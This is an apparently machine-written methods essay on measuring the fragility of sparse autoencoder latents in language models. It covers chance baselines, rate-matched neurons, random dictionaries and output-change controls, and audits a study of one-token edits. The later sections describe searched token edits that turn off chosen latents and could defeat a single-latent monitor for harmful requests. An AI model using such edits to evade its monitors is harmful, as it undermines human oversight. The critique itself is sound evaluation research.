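The dictionary from earlier has 16,384 latents, of which 67 are on at a time, so the average firing rate is 0.4%. But if 10 latents are always on and the rest fill the other 57 places equally often, the expected share is 15%, almost all of it from those 10 latents.

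Measuring the chance level is safer than calculating it. An analyst can pair each original text with a paraphrase of a different text and count how many latents are on in both. This doesn't require running the model again, since the active sets are already available.

Huang and colleagues used such a control for rare latents, with and without rank stabilization, their training penalty. The last column below corrects for chance. If $R$ is the share of latents that stay on for the true paraphrase and $R_0$ is the share that are on for the mismatched one, the corrected value is

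$$\frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

| Training | On for the true paraphrase | On for a mismatched paraphrase | Difference | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.43 |
| With rank stabilization | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

A corrected value of 0 means a paraphrase preserves no more latents than an unrelated text would, and 1 means it preserves them all. The corrected value equals one minus the ratio of the off-flip rate for true paraphrases to the rate for mismatched ones. With standard training, true paraphrases turned off 31% of the latents and mismatched ones turned off 54.8%, so keeping the meaning prevented 43% of the losses, which is a corrected value of 0.43.

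The chance level of 0.452 is surprisingly high, since the rare latents' firing rates of 0.5% to 5% would put it at 5% or less. This is probably because those firing rates come from individual tokens, whereas the paraphrase test uses averaged activations, and averaged texts resemble one another more than single tokens do. Since 0.452 is an average over latents, some of the "rare" latents must be on for at least 45% of the averaged texts. Using 5% as the chance level would give a corrected value of 0.67 instead of 0.43.

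The control also makes the training penalty look less effective. Retention rose by 6.5 points on true paraphrases but also by 5.5 on mismatched ones, so much of the improvement may have come from latents being on more often overall. The standard errors of the two mismatched figures are 0.028 and 0.017, so the size of the 5.5-point rise is uncertain. Huang and colleagues also report that false positives on unrelated text stayed low in a separate check, but give no figures.

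The difference and the corrected value give different impressions of the penalty. The difference barely moved, while the corrected value rose by seven points because fewer latents were left to lose. The difference is more informative for a monitor that has to separate one kind of text from the rest, since latents that turn on for everything don't help it do that. Publishing both retention figures lets readers calculate either measure.

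Both figures should come from the same test. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the 0.690 is well above the 0.585 in their main comparison, so combining the 0.585 with the 0.452 could be misleading. The correction is also unreliable for latents that are almost always on, because their chance level is close to 1 and the formula divides one tiny number by another.

The choice of mismatched text also matters. In Huang and colleagues' control, GPT-4o wrote both the true and mismatched paraphrases, which come from the same collection. Latents that respond to GPT-4o's style would stay on for both, so they rightly do not count in the dictionary's favor. A mismatched text on the same topic would be a stricter control, because latents that respond only to the topic would not count either.

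### Giving neurons an off state

Latents can beat chance without being more reliable than the units the model already has. The obvious units to compare them with are neurons, the entries of the hidden layer in each block's MLP (the part of the block that processes each position separately). But most modern language models use smooth activation functions, so their neurons have no natural off state.

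In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through the function $\text{SiLU}(a) = a/(1 + e^{-a})$. The product can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero, so neurons almost never flip if any nonzero value counts as on. If only positive values count, many neurons will be on at a large share of positions, whereas a typical latent is on at fewer than 1%.

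Negative values can't simply count as off, either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats positive and negative values of a neuron as separate units. For example, one neuron in layer 23 has negative values in statements about state capitals. Rescaling it could change the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most of 50 test questions. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or 28,672 units if each sign counts separately, which is close to the 32,768 latents in the Llama Scope dictionaries the paper uses for comparison.

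A rate-matched threshold gives these units an off state:

1. Measure the latent's firing rate $p$ on a corpus that doesn't include the test pairs.
2. Record the neuron's values on the same corpus, reversing their sign if the negative end is of interest.
3. Set the threshold at the value that the neuron exceeds on a share $p$ of the positions.
4. Count the neuron as on above that threshold, and calculate its off-flip rate on the same pairs as the latent's.

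If the test averages activations over texts, the first three steps should average them too. Otherwise the two units may have equal firing rates on tokens but very different ones in the test. The corpus also has to be large enough for the neuron's true firing rate to be close to the target. With a million independent positions and a firing rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 values lie above the threshold, and the true rate will be within a few percent of the target. At 0.001%, only about 10 values do, and the error is around 30%. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real errors are larger.

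Researchers must also choose which neuron values to use. Arora and colleagues compared the hidden values inside the MLP with the MLP's output vector, which many earlier comparisons had used. On a subject-verb agreement task, circuits built from the hidden values were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output vector. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, around 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and a dictionary needed about as many latents. Using the output vector as the baseline would have made the dictionaries look much better than they are.

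The fairest comparison between latents and neurons uses a dictionary trained on the MLP's output, because that output is a linear function of that layer's neurons. A residual-stream dictionary also encodes information from attention and all earlier layers. If its latents flip more often than neurons do, the cause could be the latents or the extra information.

Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with MLP neurons. Their own comparisons cover the size and accuracy of circuits. No published work appears to compare flip rates between latents and rate-matched neurons, so claims that latents are more or less fragile than neurons lack direct evidence.

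### Why the firing rates have to match

Rare units flip more often than common ones even when nothing else differs between them. To see why, take the projection of the model's activation onto some direction, and suppose that its values before and after a change, $u$ and $u'$, are both standard normal with correlation $\rho$. A unit with firing rate $p$ is on when $u$ exceeds $t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p)$. Its off-flip rate is

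$$1 - \frac{\Pr(u > t,\; u' > t)}{p}$$

When the threshold is the median, this simplifies to $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. For other thresholds it needs numerical integration. With a correlation of 0.95, the results are:

| Firing rate | Threshold, in standard deviations | Off-flip rate | Retention corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 22.1% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 33.0% | 0.67 |
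| 0.1% | 3.09 | 41.0% | 0.59 |

The direction and size of the change are the same in every row, but the off-flip rate more than triples as the firing rate falls from 50% to 1%. Someone comparing latents that are on 1% of the time with neurons split at their medians could conclude that the latents are three times as fragile, even though the thresholds cause the entire difference.

A change of a given size pushes more of a rare unit's active values below the threshold, because those values are usually closer to it. The average active value is 0.80 standard deviations above the threshold at a firing rate of 50%, but only 0.34 at 1%, because much larger values are uncommon.

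Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, as the last column shows. The chance level falls from 50% to 0.1%, but retention falls too. Comparing units with the same firing rate is a better solution.

A useful latent should have a lower off-flip rate than the table shows. If a latent responds to a clear-cut property, such as whether a text is in French, its scores should form one cluster for French texts and another for everything else. With a threshold in the gap between the clusters, few active scores would lie near it, even if French texts were rare. An off-flip rate well below that of a rate-matched normal projection is therefore a sign that the latent separates its texts cleanly.

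### Directions in the model's own activations

A direction in the residual stream makes a closer comparison than a neuron for most dictionaries, because the latent and the direction both read the same vector $x$. However, the latent's own encoder direction is usually no use as a baseline. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is on exactly when

$$w_i \cdot x > \theta_i - b_{\text{enc},i} + w_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

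where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $\theta_i$ is zero for ReLU. So the latent already is a direction with a threshold. Testing $w_i$ at that threshold would reproduce every flip, and testing it at another threshold would only measure the effect of the threshold.

TopK is an exception because whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents. Giving the encoder direction a fixed threshold, matched to the latent's firing rate, removes this competition. If flips become much rarer, competition was causing many of them. For any activation rule, projecting the model's activation directly onto the decoder direction provides a different control. It tests whether the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction is more stable than the latent itself.

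Random directions provide a baseline that involves no learning. Once their thresholds are set to match the latent's firing rate, their lengths don't matter, but the variance of the model's activations along them does. Suppose an edit adds noise with variance 1 in every direction. The values before and after the edit will have a correlation of 0.95 along a direction where the activations have variance 10, but only 0.71 where they have variance 1. A random direction with low variance is therefore an easy baseline to beat. To match the variances, an analyst can scale the latent's encoder row and the random directions to length one, then keep only the random directions along which the activations have about the same variance as along the encoder row.

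kubadvorak, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, shows how to report such a baseline for absorption, the failure in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. A standard test found absorption of capitalization in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. Yet a second test, which checks whether the model uses the supposed replacement, found no absorption in 727 tokens. Doing better than random directions may be necessary, but it doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing.

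Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are a tougher baseline. Under the equal-noise assumption, the leading ones should be more stable than almost any latent. But flipping more often than the first principal component is weak evidence against a latent, because that component may reflect something uninformative, such as position in the text. A large dictionary also can't be matched one-to-one with principal components, because GPT-2 small has only 768 per layer.

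For someone who wants to monitor a particular concept, the most relevant baseline is a probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples of that concept, because it could be used in place of the latent. The probe should fire at the same rate as the latent, and its training examples shouldn't include the test pairs. Training the probe on paraphrases would also give it an advantage over an ordinary dictionary, which hasn't been trained that way.

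### Randomly built dictionaries

A collection of separate directions still lacks the jointly learned thresholds of a dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) obtain such thresholds by training dictionaries in which some parts stay random. They trained most of these dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens.

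Their "Frozen Encoder" version fixes the encoder directions at random values and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. It is the closest match for a flip test, since flips depend on the encoder and the thresholds. The "Frozen Decoder" version fixes the decoder, so the encoder can still learn which texts turn each latent on. The "Soft-Frozen Decoder" version lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

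Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these baselines match fully trained dictionaries on standard tests, but much of the evidence for this comes from the soft-frozen version. With about 160 latents active per token, a trained JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance in the model's activations. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the frozen encoder 60% and the frozen decoder 58%. On an automated interpretability test, a trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

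The soft-frozen version can also learn a good deal, so its results don't show that learning is unnecessary. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Still, the frozen encoder did surprisingly well on some tests. When Korznikov and colleagues chose the single best latent for identifying a concept, the frozen encoder's accuracy was 65%, compared with 70% for the trained dictionary and 50% for guessing. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Such matches could also inflate scores on a stability test that picks the best latent for each concept.

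Korznikov and colleagues' main experiments don't measure flips, but the frozen encoder would be easy to use for that. If a trained dictionary and a frozen encoder have similar off-flip rates under paraphrase, the trained dictionary flips about as often as one would expect from any large set of rarely active directions. If the trained dictionary flips more, the learned encoder has probably made the description more fragile. The comparison should be between latents with similar firing rates. Matching L0 alone isn't enough, because two dictionaries with 160 active latents can have very different mixtures of common and rare ones.

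Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU to train each dictionary, but the decoder has no influence on flips. An analyst can therefore skip the training, draw random encoder directions and set a threshold for each one to match the firing rate of a trained latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses a similar control, a dictionary with random weights and a threshold tuned to give the same L0 as the original. Another of its controls keeps the encoder and shuffles the decoder's directions, which is useful for testing reconstruction but would produce exactly the same flips as the original dictionary.

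Synthetic data allow a different kind of control because the researcher knows which features should stay on. Bolik and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. When they combined two features, sufficiently wide dictionaries kept most of the latents that each feature had turned on separately. The losses they found after adding adjectives in real models are therefore not inevitable for every sparse autoencoder. But this test used only 70 features, and a dictionary may do worse with more. Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 3,200 features that differed realistically in frequency, and three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

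Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the flip measure itself, by applying it to a perfect dictionary whose latents are the true features. The SAEBench audit did this for a test of removing unwanted associations, and the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A flip measure that gave a similar result would be unsuitable for ranking dictionaries.

### Treating the baseline equally

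Analysts should test baseline units on the same pairs and positions as the latents. Some rewordings have larger effects on both latents and baseline units, and using the same pairs cancels much of that variation. Analysts can then subtract the baseline's off-flip rate from the latents' rate for each pair and estimate the uncertainty of the average difference. The rule of 3.93 standard deviations is unsuitable here because it assumes the two scores vary independently.

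The number of units tested matters whenever a paper reports the worst ones. Suppose every latent and every neuron has a true off-flip rate of 20%, and the researcher tests each on 10 texts. About six of 1,000 latents will turn off in at least 60% of the texts by chance, while there is only a 6% chance that any of 10 neurons will. Comparing the worst latents with the worst neurons would then suggest a difference in flip rates that doesn't exist.

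The baseline units should also be selected in the same way as the latents. If the latents are the most active ones for each text, the baseline units should be those furthest above their own thresholds, since units with large margins flip less. If the latents passed an interpretability test, the neurons or directions should pass it too. For a TopK dictionary, the researcher can divide each baseline unit's values by their standard deviation and keep the $k$ largest at each position, so that whether a baseline unit is active also depends on the values of the others.

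Attacks need the most care, because searching through many edits makes any unit look fragile. Testing latents with a search but neurons with a single random replacement would make the latents look far more fragile, even if both were equally easy to turn off.

The neuron needs its own search for text that turns it off, with the same number of candidates and steps, the same words to choose from and the same positions to change. If researchers instead reuse the text that turned off a latent, the neuron will usually look more robust, because the search chose that text for its effect on the latent. If they adjusted the attack's settings for latents, they should put as much effort into adjusting them for the baseline.

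The two searches should also have the same kind of goal. For an off-flip, each should try to lower the unit's value below its threshold. For an on-flip, a search that relies on the latent's activation has no gradient to follow, because the activation stays at zero until the latent turns on. A smooth neuron has a gradient almost everywhere, so this difference could make latents look harder to turn on than neurons. Using the latent's pre-activation avoids this problem.

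## Comparing latent flips with change in the model, and auditing a fragility claim

Suppose a one-word edit turns off half of a text's active latents. The dictionary is fragile if the edit barely changed the model's activation, but the flips may be correct if the edit moved the activation as far as replacing the whole text with an unrelated one would. The off-flip rate is 50% in both cases, so an analyst has to measure the change in the model separately.

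Some evidence suggests that latents reflect the model's representations even where these differ from human judgement. Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of categories such as "bird" by how many active latents each shared with the category word. These rankings were essentially uncorrelated with people's ratings of how typical each member is, but matched rankings from the model's activations more closely. So when two texts mean nearly the same to a reader but activate different latents, the model may be representing them differently too.

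Bolik and colleagues' adjective test supports the same conclusion. In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the latents that an adjective turned off had been on at an earlier layer. The model may have already used the information those latents represent and then dropped it, in which case the latents are correctly off. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test applied a later layer's dictionary to earlier layers, where it may be less accurate.

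### Measuring change in the model

The most direct measure compares the activation vectors themselves. If $x$ is the activation before an edit and $x'$ the activation after it, the relative distance is

$$r = \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors. When their lengths are equal, the relative distance is $r = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.98 still corresponds to a relative distance of 20%.

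Both measures can make a large change look small, because the activations at a given layer often share a large common component. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 9 and a text-specific vector of length 4, and all these vectors are orthogonal. The activations for two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Subtracting the average activation first reduces the similarity to zero.

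Another solution is to compare how far the edit moves the activation with the typical distance between unrelated activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports an average distance of about 82 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, so an edit that moves the activation by 20 covers about a quarter of it.

Distance treats all directions alike, although the model may use some far more than others. The usual way to find out whether a change matters to the model is to compare its predictions. If $P(v)$ and $P'(v)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to token $v$ as the next token before and after the change, the KL divergence is

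$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the only two possible tokens go from probabilities of 60% and 40% to 50% and 50%, the KL divergence is 0.02. The comparison should use a position where both texts continue in the same way, since different last words normally lead to different predictions. Even then, the comparison can miss information that the model won't use until several tokens later.

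Many analysts also check whether the most likely next token has changed. This check is easy to understand, but it has the same weakness as a flip. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, swapping the probabilities changes the top token with a KL divergence of only 0.0008. If the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% instead, the KL divergence is 0.23, but the top token stays the same.

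A probe's classification, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", also depends on a threshold. It can stay the same while the probe's score falls from far above the threshold to just above it, so the score is more informative. A linear probe also measures only one direction. In a model with 3,584 entries per activation, such as Gemma 2 9B, a change in a random direction typically moves the probe's score by only a sixtieth of the change's length. A stable probe result therefore shows that one piece of information survived, but the rest of the activation may have changed.

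### Why flips should not be divided by output change

Dividing the flip rate by the KL divergence gives flips per unit of change in the model, but this ratio is unreliable when the output hardly changes, because the divisor is close to zero. Suppose two edits each turn off 20% of the active latents, with KL divergences of 0.001 and 0.1. The ratios are 200 and 2, and their average is 101, almost all of it from the edit that changed the model less. Dividing the sum of the flip rates by the sum of the divergences gives about 4.

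Tiny output changes may be common. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations for two prompts after a model's first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps, recording the final-layer activation at each step. When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between similar prompts, it changed steadily.

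Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training. Inside a stable region, an edit could move the activation a fair distance and flip many latents while the KL divergence stayed near zero. The ratio would then be very large even if the latents described the activation correctly.

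They saw similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma, which many published flip rates come from. An analyst therefore can't assume that activation change relates to output change in the same way in every model.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* shows that the sign of a ratio can be meaningless too. The study tested how storing Gemma 2 2B's weights at lower precision affected SAE latents and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A latent survived if its activations before and after the change had a correlation above 0.9. With 6-bit weights, 48.7% of the active latents did not survive. Perplexity rose by 4.0% when measured on short separate blocks of text and fell by 3.5% when measured on overlapping windows with more context. Dividing the percentage of latents lost by the percentage change in perplexity gives about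 12 for the separate blocks and about −14 for the overlapping windows, even though the latents are the same.

With 7-bit weights, perplexity improved under both methods even though 18.7% of the latents did not survive. Perplexity is an average, so better predictions in some places can cancel worse ones elsewhere. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't cancel in this way. In the study's own checks, 7-bit weights disturbed the model's output scores more than 8-bit weights did, so the model had changed even though its perplexity improved.

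Plotting flip rates against activation change avoids dividing by a number close to zero. An analyst can group pairs by relative distance and compare flip rates within each group, then add KL divergence as a separate column. If one kind of edit flips more latents than another at the same amount of activation change, the size of the change can't explain the difference.

### Controls with the same amount of change

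Wes Gurnee's 2024 experiment on reconstruction errors is a useful template for such comparisons. Gurnee replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, and then with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than the random point did, and Gurnee called such reconstruction errors pathological. Because the two errors had the same length, the difference in their effects must have come from their directions.

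The conclusion depends on what kind of random direction is a fair comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a direction chosen without regard to this is likely to be one the model makes little use of. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with controls closer to real activations. The main options are:

| Control direction | How to make it | Drawback |
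|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw each entry independently from the same distribution | Ignores the directions in which real activations vary |
| Towards another activation | Subtract the original activation from one for another text | Also shrinks the original activation |
| Real mixture | Subtract one unrelated activation from another | Removes some features that the original may never have had |
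| Covariance-matched mixture | Do the same with random vectors that have the mean and covariance of real activations | Misses any clusters in real activations |

With either mixture, the random changes generally affected the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did. At layer 6, reconstruction errors and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, though the gap varied considerably between layers. Much of the apparent pathology therefore came from comparing the errors with an easy control, but some of it remains unexplained.

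Moving towards another activation is especially unsuitable for counting flips because it shrinks the original activation $x$, whereas a mixture leaves $x$ in place and adds something to it. Going 30% of the way to another activation $y$ replaces $x$ with $0.7x + 0.3y$. If a latent has a pre-activation of 3.0 for $x$ and −1.0 for $y$, its new pre-activation is $2.1 - 0.3 = 1.8$, so it turns off if its JumpReLU threshold is 2.0. Shrinking $x$ accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 drop.

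The same issue affects other work on how sensitive models are to different directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 responds more to changes towards activations it produces than to changes in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim argue that subtracting the original activation probably influenced an earlier result of this kind. In their tests, real and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly equal effects when neither included the original activation.

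To adapt the method to flips, an analyst can:

1. Encode the original and edited texts, and record the distance between their activations and the latents that flipped.
2. Take the difference between two activations from unrelated texts, scale it to that same distance and add it to the original activation.
3. Encode the result, count the flips, and repeat with other unrelated texts to get an average.
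4. Compare the edit with its controls, separately for small, medium and large distances.

If replacing a word with a synonym flips no more latents than the controls do, there is no sign that the dictionary is especially fragile to wording. It may respond that way to any change of that size. If the synonym flips more, the result is ambiguous, because a good dictionary should respond more to meaningful changes than to arbitrary ones. For example, if "doctor" becomes "lawyer", a latent for medicine should turn off, while a random change of the same size might leave it on.

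The most useful comparison is therefore between real edits that preserve the meaning and real edits that change it, matched by how far they move the activation. If synonyms turn off 30% of the latents and meaning-changing edits that move the activation equally far turn off 60%, the dictionary distinguishes the two kinds of edit to some extent. If both turn off 60%, it doesn't. Real edits also avoid a problem with artificial activations, since even the most realistic ones in the GPT-2 study lacked the stable regions that surround real activations.

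### What Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues conclude that small edits can change a dictionary's account of a text "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations", a claim that depends on this kind of comparison. They therefore suggest that latents may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless someone first filters out the noise.

They tested JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a TopK dictionary for Llama 3 8B, with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents each. The texts came from four collections: harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews, and sentences about art or the humanities. For each combination of dictionary and collection, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline.

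Every searched edit replaced or added one token, and Li and colleagues read the latents at the end of the fixed phrase that followed each text. They measured top-$k$ overlap and whether chosen latents flipped. The main results were:

| Edit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searched token, to disturb the latents | Overlap with the original text | About 20% to 30% |
| Searched token, to imitate an unrelated text | Overlap with the unrelated text | Nearly doubled |
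| Searched token, to flip one latent | Chosen latents that flipped | Over 60%, and about 90% when turning latents off |
| Synonym | Overlap with the original text | 66% to 73% |
| Synonym | Chosen latents that flipped | 0% |
| Searched token | Rise in a probe's misses | 0 to 4.5 percentage points |

In the examples Li and colleagues publish, the overlap with an unrelated text rises from 27–29% to 55–67%. At the upper end, a film review with one odd word overlaps nearly as much with an unrelated text as a sentence usually does with its own synonym version.

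The edits remained effective at other layers, and some edits found for one model also disturbed latents in another. This is mixed evidence that the dictionaries are at fault. The models have separately trained dictionaries with different latents, so an edit that disturbs both may depend on something about the text or about language models in general. Testing a random replacement token on the same models would show how much of the disturbance any out-of-place word would cause.

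### Whether the model really stayed the same

The main evidence that the edits did not affect the model comes from probes. For each model and collection, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to detect the collection's general topic or tone, such as whether a headline is about business. They then tested it on 600 edited texts. In four of the twelve combinations, the probe missed no more texts than before the edits. The largest rise in the miss rate was 4.5 percentage points, for positive film reviews in Gemma 2 2B.

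Even that rise could be substantial in relative terms. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts, all of which contained the concept, so they missed at most 10% of them. Going from 10% to 14.5% would increase the misses by 45%, but going from 2% to 6.5% would more than triple them. The published differences don't distinguish between these cases.

A more serious problem is that the probes test broad concepts, while many latents respond to narrow ones. In one example, "Colgate to cut workforce" becomes "Colgate mycelium cut workforce". This is still a business headline, so a business probe should classify it the same way. But if a latent responds to plans for job cuts, its activation could reasonably fall, because the phrase "to cut" is gone.

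Another edit changes "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" to "Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut", and one latent rises from 9,715th to 9th place among all the latents. Li and colleagues chose this latent because it was highly active for an unrelated headline about owners seeking a deal for a ballpark. If the latent detects property, it should activate on "estate". The published example doesn't include the latent's label, so a reader can't tell whether this is a false alarm or a correct detection.

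Li and colleagues justify one-token edits by assuming that the difference in meaning between two texts is roughly proportional to the number of tokens one would have to change. This is often reasonable, but one token can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not" in "the bridge is now safe". Taken strictly, the assumption also implies that every edit changes the meaning by some minimum amount, which rules out perfect synonyms. Making this assumption can't replace checking whether each edit preserved what the latent responds to.

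Li and colleagues also tested the probes less severely than the latents. They searched for tokens that would disturb the latents but not for tokens that would make the probes misclassify, so the results can't show that latents are easier to attack.

As a further check, Li and colleagues asked the models to summarize the original and edited texts. The odd tokens rarely appeared in the summaries, though some summaries did differ. This is weak evidence about the activation, because a summary can leave out a strange word even if that word changed the activation a great deal.

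Li and colleagues also offer an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model stayed the same. Edits meant only to disturb the latents worked better at deeper layers, and they suggest this is because small changes to the input can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations there. They attribute the trends across layers mainly to the model rather than the dictionaries. If they are right, at least some of the flips accurately reflect a change in the model's activations.

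Relative distance and KL divergence would address this directly, but Li and colleagues report neither. Both are easy to measure in this setup because every text ends with the same phrase. After a searched edit, only 20% to 30% of the originally active latents remain active. Li and colleagues chose their pairs of unrelated texts to overlap by less than 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B), so an edited text shares about as few latents with its original as an unrelated text chosen for low overlap does. If the edit also moved the activation most of the way to an unrelated text's, the dictionary correctly reflected a large change in the model. If the activation moved only a tenth of the way, the claim of fragility would be much stronger.

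Training the same probes on the latents would make the comparison with the model fairer. If a probe on the latents still recognizes business headlines after the edits, the dictionary has preserved the broad concept, as the model has, even though many individual latents changed. If that probe fails while the probe on the model's activations succeeds, the dictionary has lost information that the activations still contain.

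### How the choice of texts and latents affects the results

Choosing pairs with little initial overlap makes an increase easier to see but can also exaggerate it. Some pairs will have had unusually low overlap because of accidents of wording, and almost any edit would tend to raise their overlap towards a more typical value. This probably explains only part of the near-doubling, and replacing tokens at random would show how much.

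In the tests that flipped a single latent to match an unrelated text, Li and colleagues chose five latents that were strongly on for one text and off for the other. This excludes the permanently inactive latents found in many dictionaries. But the success rates apply only to latents already known to distinguish the two texts, so they don't measure the share of the whole dictionary that somebody could manipulate.

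However, the selection makes it more impressive that the searched edits turned off about 90% of the latents chosen for that purpose, since latents with high activations should be the hardest to turn off. This figure is an average over positions. If an edit to a ten-token text could succeed only by deleting the one word a latent responds to, the rate would be about 9%, so most of the successful edits must have left that word in the text.

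Two latents from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents with their labels and strongest examples, show this. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Li and colleagues took the sentence that activated it most, in which a man grabs a radio "which he hurled against a post". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence turned the latent off at "hurled", which was unchanged. If the latent's label is right, the latent failed to detect what the label describes. But this is a hand-picked case in which the replacement worked, so it can't establish how often such failures happen.

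Many of the latents with the lowest activations may be dead, so the synonym test's 0% rate for turning latents on is probably uninformative. Only the 0% rate for turning off the most active latents is evidence of stability.

### What ranks leave out

To flip a latent, the search tried to raise or lower its rank among all the latents. That suits a TopK dictionary, but JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so a latent ranked 20th can be off while one ranked 60th is on.

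This mismatch probably weakened the attack. Li and colleagues count a flip as successful based on whether the latent's activation is above zero, so a change in rank that leaves the latent's state unchanged shouldn't count. A search that targeted each latent's margin might well have flipped more latents. The use of rank as the target is therefore no reason to dismiss the flips reported in the Gemma dictionaries.

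The bigger gap is that Li and colleagues don't report margins or changes in activation. In their published examples, latents that the edits turned off fell from between 3rd and 16th place to between 1,247th and 53,728th, which suggests that many of the flips weren't borderline. But these examples are selected successes, and ranks can exaggerate how far a score moved because thousands of inactive latents may have similar scores.

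If the pre-activations of 131,072 latents were normally distributed, the latent in 5th place would be about 4.0 standard deviations above the average, the one in 100th place about 3.2, and the one in 1,247th place about 2.3. Falling from 100th to 1,247th place would lower a latent's pre-activation by about as much as falling from 5th to 100th. Real pre-activations aren't normally distributed, but a drop of a thousand places is still hard to interpret without knowing their values.

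Margins matter even more for the synonym result, because Huang and colleagues found that latents close to their thresholds account for most off-flips under paraphrase. The same may be true of the synonym test, which changed 27% to 34% of the top latents but never turned off the most active ones. If most of the latents that dropped out had started with small margins, the dictionary would be stable except for latents near their thresholds. Li and colleagues would have a much stronger case if many had started with large margins.

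### Which conclusions survive

Part of the case against the dictionaries holds regardless of how much the model changed. Anyone who explains a text by listing its most active latents should expect about 30% of that list to change when somebody replaces one word with a synonym, and it makes little difference to them whether the dictionary or the model is the cause. The synonym result involves no attacker or strange tokens, and all five dictionaries tested gave similar figures.

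Li and colleagues are also right that a monitor can fail because of a single latent. If a company monitors only one latent, a probe that still works doesn't help unless the company uses it too. The monitor would miss the request even if the model's activation changed so much that turning the latent off was correct.

However, this is a practical failure only if the edited request still gets a harmful answer. An out-of-place word can make a request confusing or change what it asks for. Li and colleagues checked whether a probe still classified the edited requests as harmful, which doesn't show whether they would still get harmful answers. Their search also used the weights of both the model and the dictionary, which many attackers wouldn't have. Transfer between models might reduce that obstacle, but they tested it only for large groups of latents, not for turning off a chosen one.

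| Conclusion | How well the study supports it | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A searched one-token edit can turn off a strongly active latent | Well supported for these dictionaries | Margins, to show how large the changes were |
| A synonym changes about 30% of the most active latents | Well supported | Margins, to separate borderline flips from large ones |
| Synonyms often turn off the most active latents | Contradicted by the synonym test | A wider range of paraphrases |
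| The latents change much more than the model does | Not established | Relative distance, KL divergence and controls of equal size |
| Latents are easier to attack than the model's own units | Not tested | Equal searches against probes and rate-matched neurons |
| A monitor based on one latent is unsafe against attackers | Plausible | Whether the edited requests still get harmful answers |

Li and colleagues have published their code and data, which should make several of these measurements easy. Computing distances, margins and KL divergences would only require running the original and edited texts through the models again. Comparing the latents with probes or neurons would take more work, because each probe or neuron would need its own search.
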